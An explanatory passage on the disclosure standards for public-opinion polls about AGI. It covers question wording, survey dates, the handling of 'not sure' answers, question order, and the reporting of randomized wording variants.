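*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, requires pollsters to publish the exact wording and answer options with the results, along with any earlier material that might reasonably have influenced the answers. They must also give the survey dates and explain how they recruited and weighted the sample. For an AGI poll, the wording includes any definition, and pollsters should say whether everyone saw it or had to click for it. The dates are particularly important because answers may change after a major AI announcement.

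A report should also give the share of people who answered "not sure" and explain how it counted those who skipped the question. Pew Research Center (2025) explains in its results on AI that, where "not sure" was a choice, "no answer" covers only people who skipped the question online or refused to answer by telephone. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether "20% say AGI exists" means 20% of everyone or 20% of those with an opinion.

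Question order is harder to reconstruct from a partial report. YouGov's *Fields of Knowledge* states that the survey included 65 questions it doesn't report, but readers would also need to know whether any of them came before the reported questions and could have affected the answers. The guidance in AAPOR's *Disclosure Standards* is that pollsters need to publish an unreported question only if it could reasonably have influenced the published results. It also advises putting unreported questions last.

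This guidance leaves a gap for polls that randomly assign people different wordings. A pollster could ask all four versions of the AGI question and publish only the one that got the most yes answers. The other three wouldn't count as influences on the published answers, because different people saw them. The code also forbids knowingly choosing methods that give misleading conclusions and requires a balanced account of the findings, but readers can't judge the balance without knowing that the other versions exist. A report on such a poll should therefore include the wording, sample size and results of every version.
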